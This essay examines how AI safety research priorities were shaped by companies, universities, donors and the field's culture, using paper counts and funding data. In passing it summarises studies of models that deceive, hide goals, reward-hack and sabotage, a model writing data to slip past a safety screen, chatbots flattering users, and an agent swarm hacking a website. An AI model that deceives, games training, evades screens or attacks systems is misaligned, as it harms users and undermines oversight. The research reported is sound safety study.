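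There were good reasons to keep *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* focused, but it is a mistake to treat its five problems as a complete list. For example, if a cleaning robot does what its designers wanted and puts the office's cleaners out of work, that is not an accident under the paper's definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases to find what the framework missed. It points out that the framework classifies failures by where the technical design process went wrong. Someone who classifies failures this way is unlikely to conclude that the fault lay in how a company used the system.

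Company employment may have influenced the second agenda's scope, but comparing the two agendas is a poor way to find out. The first is a broad statement of priorities for a whole research community, and the second is a paper for machine learning researchers, so we would expect it to be narrower even if all its authors had worked at universities.

A clearer change is the move from MIRI's abstract mathematics to experiments on current systems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, noted that MIRI and FHI had not focused much on modern machine learning. It also said that even small accidents could cause "a justified loss of trust in automated systems". Work on current systems is more useful to a company, so the change is consistent with companies favoring research that helps their products. But Liang, Dietterich and other academics were already moving in the same direction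 with FLI's money, so companies were at most one cause.

### How a community learns which problems count

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, explain the field's choices by looking at the community that makes them. They argue that several overlapping groups merged into an "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its central ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future; and the study of threats to humanity's survival.

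Ahmed and colleagues examined the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They describe a hypothetical student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, debates AI on these forums, takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety papers after work. Such a person could join a company already convinced that the main problem is technical, so the company would not need to assign them that problem.

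By 2016, the same small network connected the early institutes, a major donor, and Amodei and his colleagues at Google and OpenAI. In their paper, they thanked Dewey, Toby Ord of FHI, Jessica Taylor of MIRI, and Holden Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, among others, for helpful discussions.

Critics see a danger in this closeness. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues to warn of a "monoculture" in AI safety that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes formal standards that would make the field's claims easier for outsiders to challenge. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites scholars who think the field's ties to effective altruism made its members too alike and shut out other voices. It also describes how a separate field, AI ethics, formed from the mid-2010s onward with its own conferences. Some of the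 systemic research missing from AI safety may therefore have been done in AI ethics.

Ahmed and colleagues' sociological work supports a version of the disciplinary habit explanation in which the habit belongs to a movement instead of a university subject. It is weaker evidence about the early years, because much of what they describe, including a large inflow of cryptocurrency money in 2022, came later. The fact that the movement's members shared a culture also doesn't mean they were wrong about which problems mattered.

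Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue in *Introduction for the special issue* that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. This does not fit MIRI's early work if the industrialists are the heads of AI companies. It fits somewhat better if they include donors such as Thiel and Musk, but a donor who funds a group because he likes its ideas has not necessarily changed those ideas.

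### Decisive and neglected problems

A simpler defence of the early researchers is that they chose technical problems because these were decisive and almost nobody else was working on them. Liability laws and plans to share profits will not help much if a superhuman AI system resists correction, but people still have a chance to settle such questions if they can correct it. On this view, it makes sense to solve the technical problem first, even if the danger is unlikely. Russell and colleagues compared a modest investment in this research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though most houses never burn down.

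The claim of neglect is convincing for 2015. Economists already studied automation and lawyers studied liability, although few of them concentrated on advanced AI. Very few people anywhere studied how to make an AI system accept being switched off. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* called FLI's programme an important step for a "nascent field". But neglect is a reason to spend the next dollar on a subject, and that reason weakens as more money arrives.

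It is much more doubtful that the technical problems were decisive. An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly could make that owner extremely powerful. Research on corrigibility would not prevent this, and might make it worse by giving the owner firmer control of the system. The early researchers knew that people could be part of the danger. The proposal for Bostrom's policy centre warned of "bad actors", such as irresponsible governments, and argued that society needed to prepare policies long before superhuman AI arrived.

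Part of the disagreement is about what the field is for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find in *What Is AI Safety?* that many people in the field describe its goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems. This is one reason their usage does not fit the simple definition of AI safety as research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Someone whose goal is to prevent such catastrophes would no more fault the field for doing little research on wages than they would fault cancer medicine for it. But a catastrophe can also have social causes, so even this narrower goal does not justify an entirely technical agenda.

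### Who started the technical focus, and who kept it

The technical focus did not originate with today's frontier AI companies. MIRI had it from its early years, and FLI planned a technical majority for its grants before OpenAI existed. The early researchers' sincerity is also easier to believe because most of them held their views before they had an AI product to protect. Amodei and several of his co-authors later became leaders of frontier companies, but the problems they took with them were already under discussion.

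The dates cannot show why the focus lasted, because a company can benefit from an agenda it didn't invent. It can hire people who already work on the problems it likes and leave the others to find money elsewhere. American car makers did not invent the focus on careless drivers, but their support helped keep it going. AI companies could have done the same with the technical half of the 2015 priorities. Their later publications are better evidence of whether they did than anything written before they existed.

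We also can't learn much about technology donors' influence from the order of events, because they were there almost from the beginning. Thiel and Musk may simply have backed people whose ideas they found persuasive. To tell whether their money changed the agenda, we would need to know what MIRI, FHI and the rejected applicants would have studied with money from someone else.

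## What AI companies and universities publish on safety

Between January 2022 and July 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published at least 80 papers on how to make AI models safe. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted these papers using a list of eleven approaches and found none for two of them. They counted a paper if one of the companies had put it on its website or employed its first author, and they classified each paper based on its title and abstract.

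| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements of their answers, including answers that are hard to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate the numbers inside a model into concepts that people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep a model's behaviour acceptable in unfamiliar situations and under attack | 10 |
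| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a weapon | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce any tendency to acquire resources or influence | 3 |
| Honesty | Make a model's statements match the information it has learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Replace today's methods with ones that allow stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs | 2 |
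| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Deliberately build a model with a dangerous trait in order to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a model could do even if it worked against its developer | 0 |

Human feedback accounts for 39% of the papers and interpretability for 24%. In the usual form of human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Researchers developed this as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful. It works less well on tasks that people can't easily check, so researchers have tried having a second AI model judge the answers against written principles, or having two models argue while a person decides which is right.

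Model organisms in AI safety are models that researchers deliberately train to be misaligned, meaning inclined to act in ways their developer does not want. The term comes from biology, where scientists experiment on mice to learn about people. For example, researchers who worry that future models will deceive people can train a simple model to deceive now, then check whether their safety methods remove the deception.

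Multi-agent safety comes closest to a systemic problem, because the danger comes from interactions between systems. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another in ways nobody had intended, and the stock market briefly lost about a trillion dollars. The zero in the table understates the companies' interest. Google DeepMind has a team working on game theory and had already published tests of cooperation between AI systems, but the search missed these papers, some because their titles lacked the right keywords.

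### What a company gains from safety research

Delaney and colleagues also asked which approaches a company has commercial reasons to pursue. They considered three incentives:

- Reputation: safety research can attract customers and staff, and can prevent embarrassing failures.
- Regulation: it can help a company comply with the law, though it can also give lawmakers reasons to pass new laws.
- Usefulness: it can make the company's products better.

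Training on human feedback benefits a company by making its chatbots less offensive, less likely to give illegal advice and more pleasant to use. Research on model organisms, such as models deliberately built to deceive, could harm the company. The public might be alarmed to learn that it builds such models, and regulators might treat the results as evidence that they should step in. After an accident, a court might also be more likely to find the company negligent if it had already published research on the danger.

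These incentives only partly match the number of papers on each topic. Interpretability came second, even though most customers never notice it and it improves products only indirectly. The companies published only three papers on honesty, even though a chatbot that invents fewer facts is a better product. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability may reflect the values and history of Anthropic, which wrote most of those papers, and that companies may keep commercially valuable work on honesty to themselves. Both suggestions are plausible, but the three incentives could be made to fit almost any result if founders' values can explain a surplus of papers and secrecy can explain a shortage.

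The study cannot show whether companies prefer technical problems to systemic ones, because it covered only technical research on developing safe models. It excluded systemic safety, technical work that supports regulation, and ways to reduce the risks of systems already in use. A company's papers on job loss, for example, would not have been counted. The study also included no university papers for comparison.

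### A forecast that partly failed

In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would continue to neglect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design unless their incentives changed. But they said Anthropic might continue to work on model organisms, because its researchers had pioneered them.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to deceive and found that standard safety training generally failed to stop them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. Later that year, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that a model that learned to cheat on real training tasks also began to attempt sabotage.

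Anthropic was still doing such work in October 2026, when Balcells Obeso and colleagues published *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. After repeated attempts against the screen, Claude succeeded, mostly by writing fiction and role-play.

OpenAI is a better test of the forecast because the exception did not cover it. In 2025, its researchers published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models to give bad answers on narrow subjects, found that the models misbehaved much more widely, and examined the models' internals for the cause. More than one company had therefore stopped neglecting this kind of research.

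These papers are a sample and don't show what share of company research now concerns model organisms. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by the research firm Arb Research, lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI, but it doesn't divide each company's work by topic. It is also a rough guide. One organisation complained that a language model appeared to have invented the titles listed for its work.

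Delaney and colleagues probably underestimated how useful model organisms are to companies. A company that trains models on huge amounts of text needs to know whether its screens will catch harmful data, which Balcells Obeso and colleagues tested. Delaney and colleagues may also have misjudged how this research affects a company's reputation. Anthropic presents itself as taking the dangers of AI seriously, so alarming results may improve its standing with the customers and researchers it wants to attract.

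This research does not fit easily with the sponsor interest explanation, because companies published it even though it gives regulators evidence that ordinary training can produce a model that cheats and sabotages. But an AI company can offer to solve the problem of a misaligned model, and solving it requires more of what the company already does. It would be much harder for a company to publish evidence that its size was the danger.

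The evidence on multi-agent safety is mixed. A later count of company research up to March 2025 found safety work on AI agents "notably absent". In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Distributional AGI Safety*, which argues that very capable AI may first appear as a group of cooperating systems and discusses how to govern such a group, but one theoretical paper does not disprove the forecast. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 24 outputs on aligning several AI systems at once but does not show how many came from companies.

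The forecast seems to have held for safety by design. The same survey lists only five outputs on AI systems with formal guarantees of safety, compared with 44 on a single interpretability method. But companies are not alone in neglecting this approach. MIRI, whose mathematical research belongs to this category, moved away from it because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Since MIRI had championed the approach, its loss of confidence gives the merit explanation more weight. The British government was more hopeful and committed £59 million to a programme on guaranteed safety.

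### Research on products in use

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined what happens after a company releases a product, which the earlier count had left out. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities: Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington. They used keywords and a language model to class 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability.

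By this measure, companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety, compared with 12% for universities. Most of the companies' safety research was on testing models or on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. Universities had come to do almost all of the research on bias.

Strauss and colleagues then searched for papers on the risks of AI in everyday use, including its effects on medicine, finance and people's beliefs. They found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered these subjects. Both figures are shares of all the papers on generative AI, not of the 1,178 safety papers. The table gives the number of papers on each subject, with the rate per 1,000 papers in brackets. Each institution gets credit only for its share of a paper's authors.

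| Subject | Universities | Companies | Share classed as safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (15) | 9 (6) | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (15) | 8 (5) | 38% |
| Finance | 36 (10) | 9 (6) | 18% |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 (8) | 24 (16) | 55% |
| Behaviour, such as flattery, persuasion and addictiveness | 16 (4) | 6 (4) | 38% |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (4) | 5 (3) | 28% |
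| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 (4) | 7 (5) | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 (1) | 2 (1) | 94% |

Among university papers, 94% also neglected these subjects, a difference of two percentage points from company papers. That is weak evidence that funding is associated with topic. If company money were the main reason for the neglect, we would expect universities to study these subjects far more than companies do.

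The breakdown by subject is more informative than the total. Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, which fits the product usefulness explanation, since customers want chatbots that don't make things up. Without accuracy, the gap widens to about 3% for companies against 5% for universities. Universities were well ahead on medicine and misinformation. Some of them have hospitals, so their lead on medicine may be due more to their staff than to their funding. Companies published about as often as universities on audits and on how chatbots manipulate people, although under the sponsor interest explanation we would expect them to avoid both subjects. But the numbers are tiny, and the behaviour category also includes reward hacking, a technical problem that companies have their own reasons to study.

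The search was also crude. It counted any paper with "financial" in its title or abstract, including papers on using AI to analyse markets, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. It would have missed a paper on lonely people who confide in a chatbot unless the paper used a word such as "addictive".

A small gap between the companies' and universities' rates does not rule out company influence, because companies may limit what universities are able to study. Only the company has records of what millions of people ask its chatbot, how it answers and when its safeguards fail. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have good commercial reasons to keep these records private, since they could reveal bias or manipulation and lead to lawsuits. If so, companies may publish little on products in use because they prefer not to, while university researchers who want to study those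 products may publish little because they lack the data. The two rates would then look similar even though the companies were responsible for both.

Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers access to this data, so the finding suits their case. They blame the neglect both on commerce and on the view that the danger lies in the model itself, which shaped the field before the companies arrived. Their most suggestive evidence about commerce is that OpenAI's early work, from around 2019, covered how people would use and misuse a released model, and that the company later shifted its focus to existential risks and profitable applications. But they cite only a few early papers and do not show that anyone at OpenAI told researchers to stop.

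### Chatbots in court

None of the papers on behaviour that Strauss and colleagues found dealt with addiction to chatbots or people's relationships with chatbots. By then, Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, faced lawsuits alleging that its bots were addictive by design and had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

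These are allegations, and lawsuits are a poor guide to how common or serious a harm is. People sue over injuries they can see and trace to a company, so nobody is likely to sue over a slow loss of trust in the news. Still, the suits suggest that researchers gave too little attention to what long conversations do to vulnerable people.

Companies published some research on the subject. In 2025, Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that very heavy use correlated with signs of dependence. Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, had shown in 2023 that chatbots tend to flatter their users. Training on human feedback was a likely cause, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. This approach, which had the most company safety papers, had therefore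 probably contributed to one of the harms that researchers were neglecting, and a company's own researchers were among the first to report it.

The method may explain how this happened. Human feedback rewards answers that people like at the time, so a team that judges its work by such ratings will not notice a harm that develops over months, even if nobody wants to hide it.

### What appears at academic conferences

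*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is the newest large count, and it covers the whole field rather than a few institutions. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), and totaled 2,182 over the six years.

The count does not separate papers by funder, but it can be compared with the companies' 80 papers. The table's categories match only roughly, and the conference figures include papers by company researchers.

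| Topic | Companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Conferences, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and oversight | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Robustness and simulated attacks | 13% | 25% |
| Safety by design, or mathematical theory of agents | 3% | 2% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 0.9% |
| Control | 0% | 0.1% |

The same three topics lead both lists. Companies put a much larger share of their effort into human feedback, the approach with the most obvious benefit to their products. They published relatively less on robustness, but Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies withhold some of this work to avoid helping attackers. The topics that companies neglected in 2024 are also rare at conferences, where most authors have no commercial reason to avoid them. This is partly because much work on control and model organisms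 appears on websites and never goes to a conference.

Conference research on safety also focuses heavily on the models themselves. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while 1.1% studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in actual use. Only 11% of abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups. Research on the catastrophes that motivate many people in the field was also scarce, with dangerous abilities, biological weapons, scheming models and control together making up 28 of 2,182 papers.

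Silva also counted 4,226 papers on AI ethics, many of them at the same conferences. Ethics researchers looked beyond the model more often, as 10% of their papers studied people and 5% drew on systems in use. But they too relied mostly on automated measurements, and nearly two-thirds of their papers were about fairness or privacy. Only 58 concerned labour, including the work of people who label data for AI companies. AI ethics has its own history and includes many critics of the industry. If it also neglects work and wages, the reason is more likely to be how computer scientists are trained than what AI companies want. Economists study these subjects but publish elsewhere.

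Silva is mainly concerned with harm to Black people, and reports that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. This result is partly due to the definitions, which class most research on bias as ethics. But in a check that did not depend on those definitions, only three of 254 papers on race described the harm in the language of safety. The others included research showing that filters for toxic language, themselves a safety measure, harm speakers of African American English. This research exists, but people who read only safety papers would not come across it.

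Silva attributes the omission to the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement, which some scholars trace to eugenics. The counts cannot test that explanation, because they would look the same if researchers on bias preferred the conferences their colleagues attend.

### Company money at universities

Companies also fund research by university staff, and universities have reason to accept the money. In 2021 the American government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

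In the same year Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla published *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They argued that such funding improves a company's image, influences the questions scientists ask and helps the company find sympathetic academics. According to a later summary of their results, 59% of the papers they examined on the ethics and social effects of AI had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. These ties gave companies an opportunity to influence the debate, but do not prove that the debate changed.

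*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers AI research in general. It examines 49,811 papers from ten conferences and uses their acknowledgements to identify funders. Nearly all of its detailed results concern 2018 to 2022. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers and public or charitable bodies 51%, while the rest named no funder. Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that named no funder.

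The topics differed much less than the citations. Gnewuch and Ruas recorded which fields each group cited, though they did not classify the papers by topic. Ten fields, most of them in computer science, received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, 75% in papers with public or charitable funding and 72% in the rest. The top four fields were the same for all three groups. Company-funded papers cited linguistics a little more, while publicly funded ones leaned towards theory.

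Gnewuch and Ruas take this similarity as a sign of the companies' influence, because they think everyone has come to work on what companies favour. That might be true, but they would surely have taken a large difference as a sign of influence too, so neither result is good evidence of it. To tell whether the companies had this influence, we would need to know whether publicly funded researchers moved towards the companies' subjects after the money arrived or had been working on them all along.

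Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, identified 1,919 papers with both company and university authors among 20,549 papers at two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. They trained a language model to distinguish the abstracts of these papers from those of papers with no company authors. With equal numbers of each, the model was right 61% of the time, compared with 49% for random guessing, and they concluded that the content differed little. University researchers were first authors of about 80% of the joint papers in most years, so companies don't usually seem to have led the writing.

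This is some evidence against the idea that working with a company transforms what academics study, but it has two weaknesses. First, the group without company authors may include many papers that a company paid for, since Yamauchi and Katsurai looked at employers and not at funding. Second, safety is a small part of AI research, so companies could have discouraged all their partners from studying job loss and the abstracts as a whole would hardly have changed. Microsoft and Alibaba had the most joint papers. Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the top ten companies.

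In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Google, Meta, Microsoft or X. They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed them anywhere in the text.

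Bak-Coleman and colleagues then grouped the papers by subject. Company ties were about as common in research on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis as in the whole collection. They were more common in research on why people share misinformation, and scarce in research on how the platforms themselves work. We would expect this pattern if companies preferred scientists to study the user instead of the product, much as car makers preferred to talk about drivers rather than cars. The researchers say they cannot prove that the money caused it. Psychologists who run experiments on false headlines may simply have been the people who applied for funding.

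A company may be able to change a field's priorities without changing any scientist's mind or limiting what they can study. If it supports a few researchers whose subjects it likes, year after year, it can help them publish more and become prominent. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no company ties for most of the 1,210 authors, and the best-connected tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Academics with several papers about social media in these journals nearly always had company ties, and so did about a third of the academic editors who handled such papers.

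The same research casts doubt on counts that depend on acknowledgements. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared the editors' CVs with public records and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors. If AI researchers disclose as little, many of the papers that Gnewuch and Ruas classed as having no company funding may have had company-funded authors, which would make the groups look more alike than they are. Such counts also miss conference sponsorship. It is common in computer science, but *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) reports that earlier studies of its effects come mostly from medicine and public health.

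Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI safety that sorts university papers by both topic and funder. Such a study would have to use CVs and grant records as well as acknowledgements, and follow the same researchers before and after they accepted company money.

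## Donors whose wealth comes from AI

Many AI safety researchers work at nonprofits that depend on donations, rather than at companies or universities. Only a few donors give large sums, and most of them own or once bought a stake in a company whose products the researchers study.

### Who pays for independent research

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest for grant seekers, estimates how much each funder gives to AI safety. The table shows six of the largest funders. The 2021 investments are those Anthropic named when it announced its first funding round.

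| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money and tie to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna; Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy people whom it advises, so the ties vary |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
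| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Also invests for profit; put money into Anthropic in 2021 under an earlier name |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 round |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt; Eric Schmidt used to run Google and invested in Anthropic in 2021 |

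The digest describes many of these numbers as best guesses. The $400 million excludes any grants Coefficient Giving did not publish. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain because it is an inference from the foundation's grants so far and its plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. Investors may also have sold shares since 2021.

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, supplied almost three-quarters of the 2025 money in the digest. If the forecasts are right, its share will fall to a little over half in 2026, even though its own giving will more than double. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by Coefficient staff from spring 2026, predicts about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and more from other donors. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger,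 2026) reports that Coefficient's giving in 2025 exceeded $1 billion across all causes, including global health and animal welfare. Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures.

One employee can decide where a great deal of this money goes. According to the recruiting post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, about as much as Tallinn's whole fund gives away.

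The list of funders also makes the money look more independent than it is. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. FAR.AI also makes grants to other researchers with money from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, according to its *Grantmaking* page. Companies sometimes pay outsiders more directly. For example, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an international research fund (*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*).

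Coefficient Giving accepts that this concentration is a problem. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it asked other donors to correct its "blind spots". As an example, it said it had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and that a smaller fund had started paying for such research first. Coefficient Giving was therefore admitting that it had spent too little on technical work, which critics of the technical agenda would not have expected.

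### Redwood Research and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two main outside organisations to analyse the breach, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient Giving helped start. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November. Coefficient's CEO, Alexander Berger, told Smith that this kind of expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

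Redwood pioneered research on control, which means limiting the damage a hostile model could do. The topic is almost absent from the counts of company and conference papers, but the British government's AI Security Institute now works on it too. This is good evidence that a donor can bring research to a subject that companies and universities had neglected, although this subject was another technical one.

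Redwood was examining OpenAI with help from Coefficient, whose founders had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. If those founders had cared only about their investment, they might have welcomed a report that embarrassed OpenAI, unless it led to rules that also hurt Anthropic. Smith reports no attempt by Coefficient to influence the analysis. OpenAI had a more direct opportunity to influence it, because it chose the investigators and they presumably needed its cooperation.

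In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) generalized from the case, concluding that independent scrutiny of frontier AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A derivative is a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. Donors can pay for more scrutiny when AI shares rise and less when they fall. A serious accident might make the shares crash, and the money would then shrink just when outside investigators had the most to do.

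Stan's description fits future donations better than it fits the Redwood grant. Moskovitz was already a billionaire from Facebook, and Coefficient made the grant a year before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public.

### How much money is coming

Berger told Smith in September 2026 that AI wealth could add "$40-ish billion" a year to American philanthropy. The figure was a projection from a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give away $37 billion. Berger compared the sum to four or five Gates Foundations, but said it would be less than 10% of all American giving.

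Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion in the listing and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

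Together, the founders' pledges and the fund come to about $187 billion. At Ransohoff's rate of 10%, they would pay out nearly $19 billion a year. That is about half of Berger's projection, without counting anything from OpenAI or from Anthropic's 5,300 employees.

The value of the pledges depends on the value of the shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, published in March 2026, put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, based on investors' $380 billion valuation of Anthropic the month before. The total roughly tripled in nine months although no one pledged more, and it could fall as quickly.

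Much of the money may also arrive late or go elsewhere. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". People in these circles also give generously to global health and animal welfare. But AI safety is a small field, and the digest's forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, so a tenth of that $19 billion would double its donations.

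### What the donors support

In its 2025 appeal to other donors, Coefficient Giving described nine examples of work it had funded. The table classifies them as technical, systemic or mixed. Technical work deals with AI models, their safeguards or their output, or trains people to do so. Systemic work deals with who builds, holds, uses or governs AI, and mixed work fits both descriptions.

| Work funded | Class |
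|---|---|
| Tests of models' abilities in hacking and biology | Technical |
| Redwood's research on control | Technical |
| Tools for proving that AI-written code is correct | Technical |
| Scholarships and career grants for technical researchers | Technical |
| Data on AI investment, semiconductors and governance | Systemic |
| Think-tank research on controls built into chips and on keeping models secure | Systemic |
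| Public data on computing power and trends in AI models | Mixed |
| A research programme in safety, interpretability and governance | Mixed |
| Introductory courses on AI safety | Mixed |

By this rule, four of the nine examples are technical, two are systemic and three are mixed. Someone else might count the research on chips as technical, since engineers would have to build the controls, leaving only one systemic example. Coefficient chose these nine to impress donors, and it made 226 published AI safety grants in 2025, so the split is only a rough guide to its grantmaking.

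Both systemic examples mainly help governments track AI or restrict access to it. None of the nine examples deals with job loss, the effects of chatbots on their users, or the power of the companies themselves.

Other calls for proposals lean toward systemic work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work in five areas. Four of them (policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis) are systemic by the same rule, and the fifth, technical AI governance, is mixed. Grants typically ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year. But every project had to help prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, so a study of slowly falling wages would probably not have qualified. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a fund with a similar focus, though it also covers how to govern a world in which AI can do most of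 what people can.

The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists eleven priorities for Jaan Tallinn. Seven are systemic and would restrict AI from outside the model, through measures such as speed limits, liability laws, committees with a veto and certificates for data centres. One, safety specifications for AI, is technical, and the other three, which include healthcare technology, are neither. These are aims rather than grants, so they do not show where the money went. Still, speed limits on AI seem unlikely to protect his investment in Anthropic, whose first funding round he led.

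The companies' own wealth may end up funding more research on everyday harms than the older safety donors do. The OpenAI Foundation has economic impact as one of its main causes, and its AI safety work includes AI's effects on young people. Anthropic has said its new fund might focus on the labour market, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

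We would not expect this funding if sponsors simply avoided subjects that threaten them. Several states are suing OpenAI over harm to children, and job loss is one of the most common complaints about the industry. But the grants could respond to these criticisms without threatening the sponsors' interests. A fund for the labour market might pay for retraining but not for work on who should own the machines. A foundation concerned about young people might teach parents to supervise chatbot use, or it might pay independent researchers to study how ChatGPT affects teenagers. We will be able to tell which approach the sponsors take once there are enough grants to classify.

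### Who decides what is missing

Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* attributes gaps in the field mainly to a shortage of promising applications. Its examples of gaps include security software and policy work in neglected countries. The explanation may be right, but applicants often design projects to suit funders, as the researchers interviewed for *Money Flows* did. People who want to study AI and wages may assume Coefficient would turn them down and not apply.

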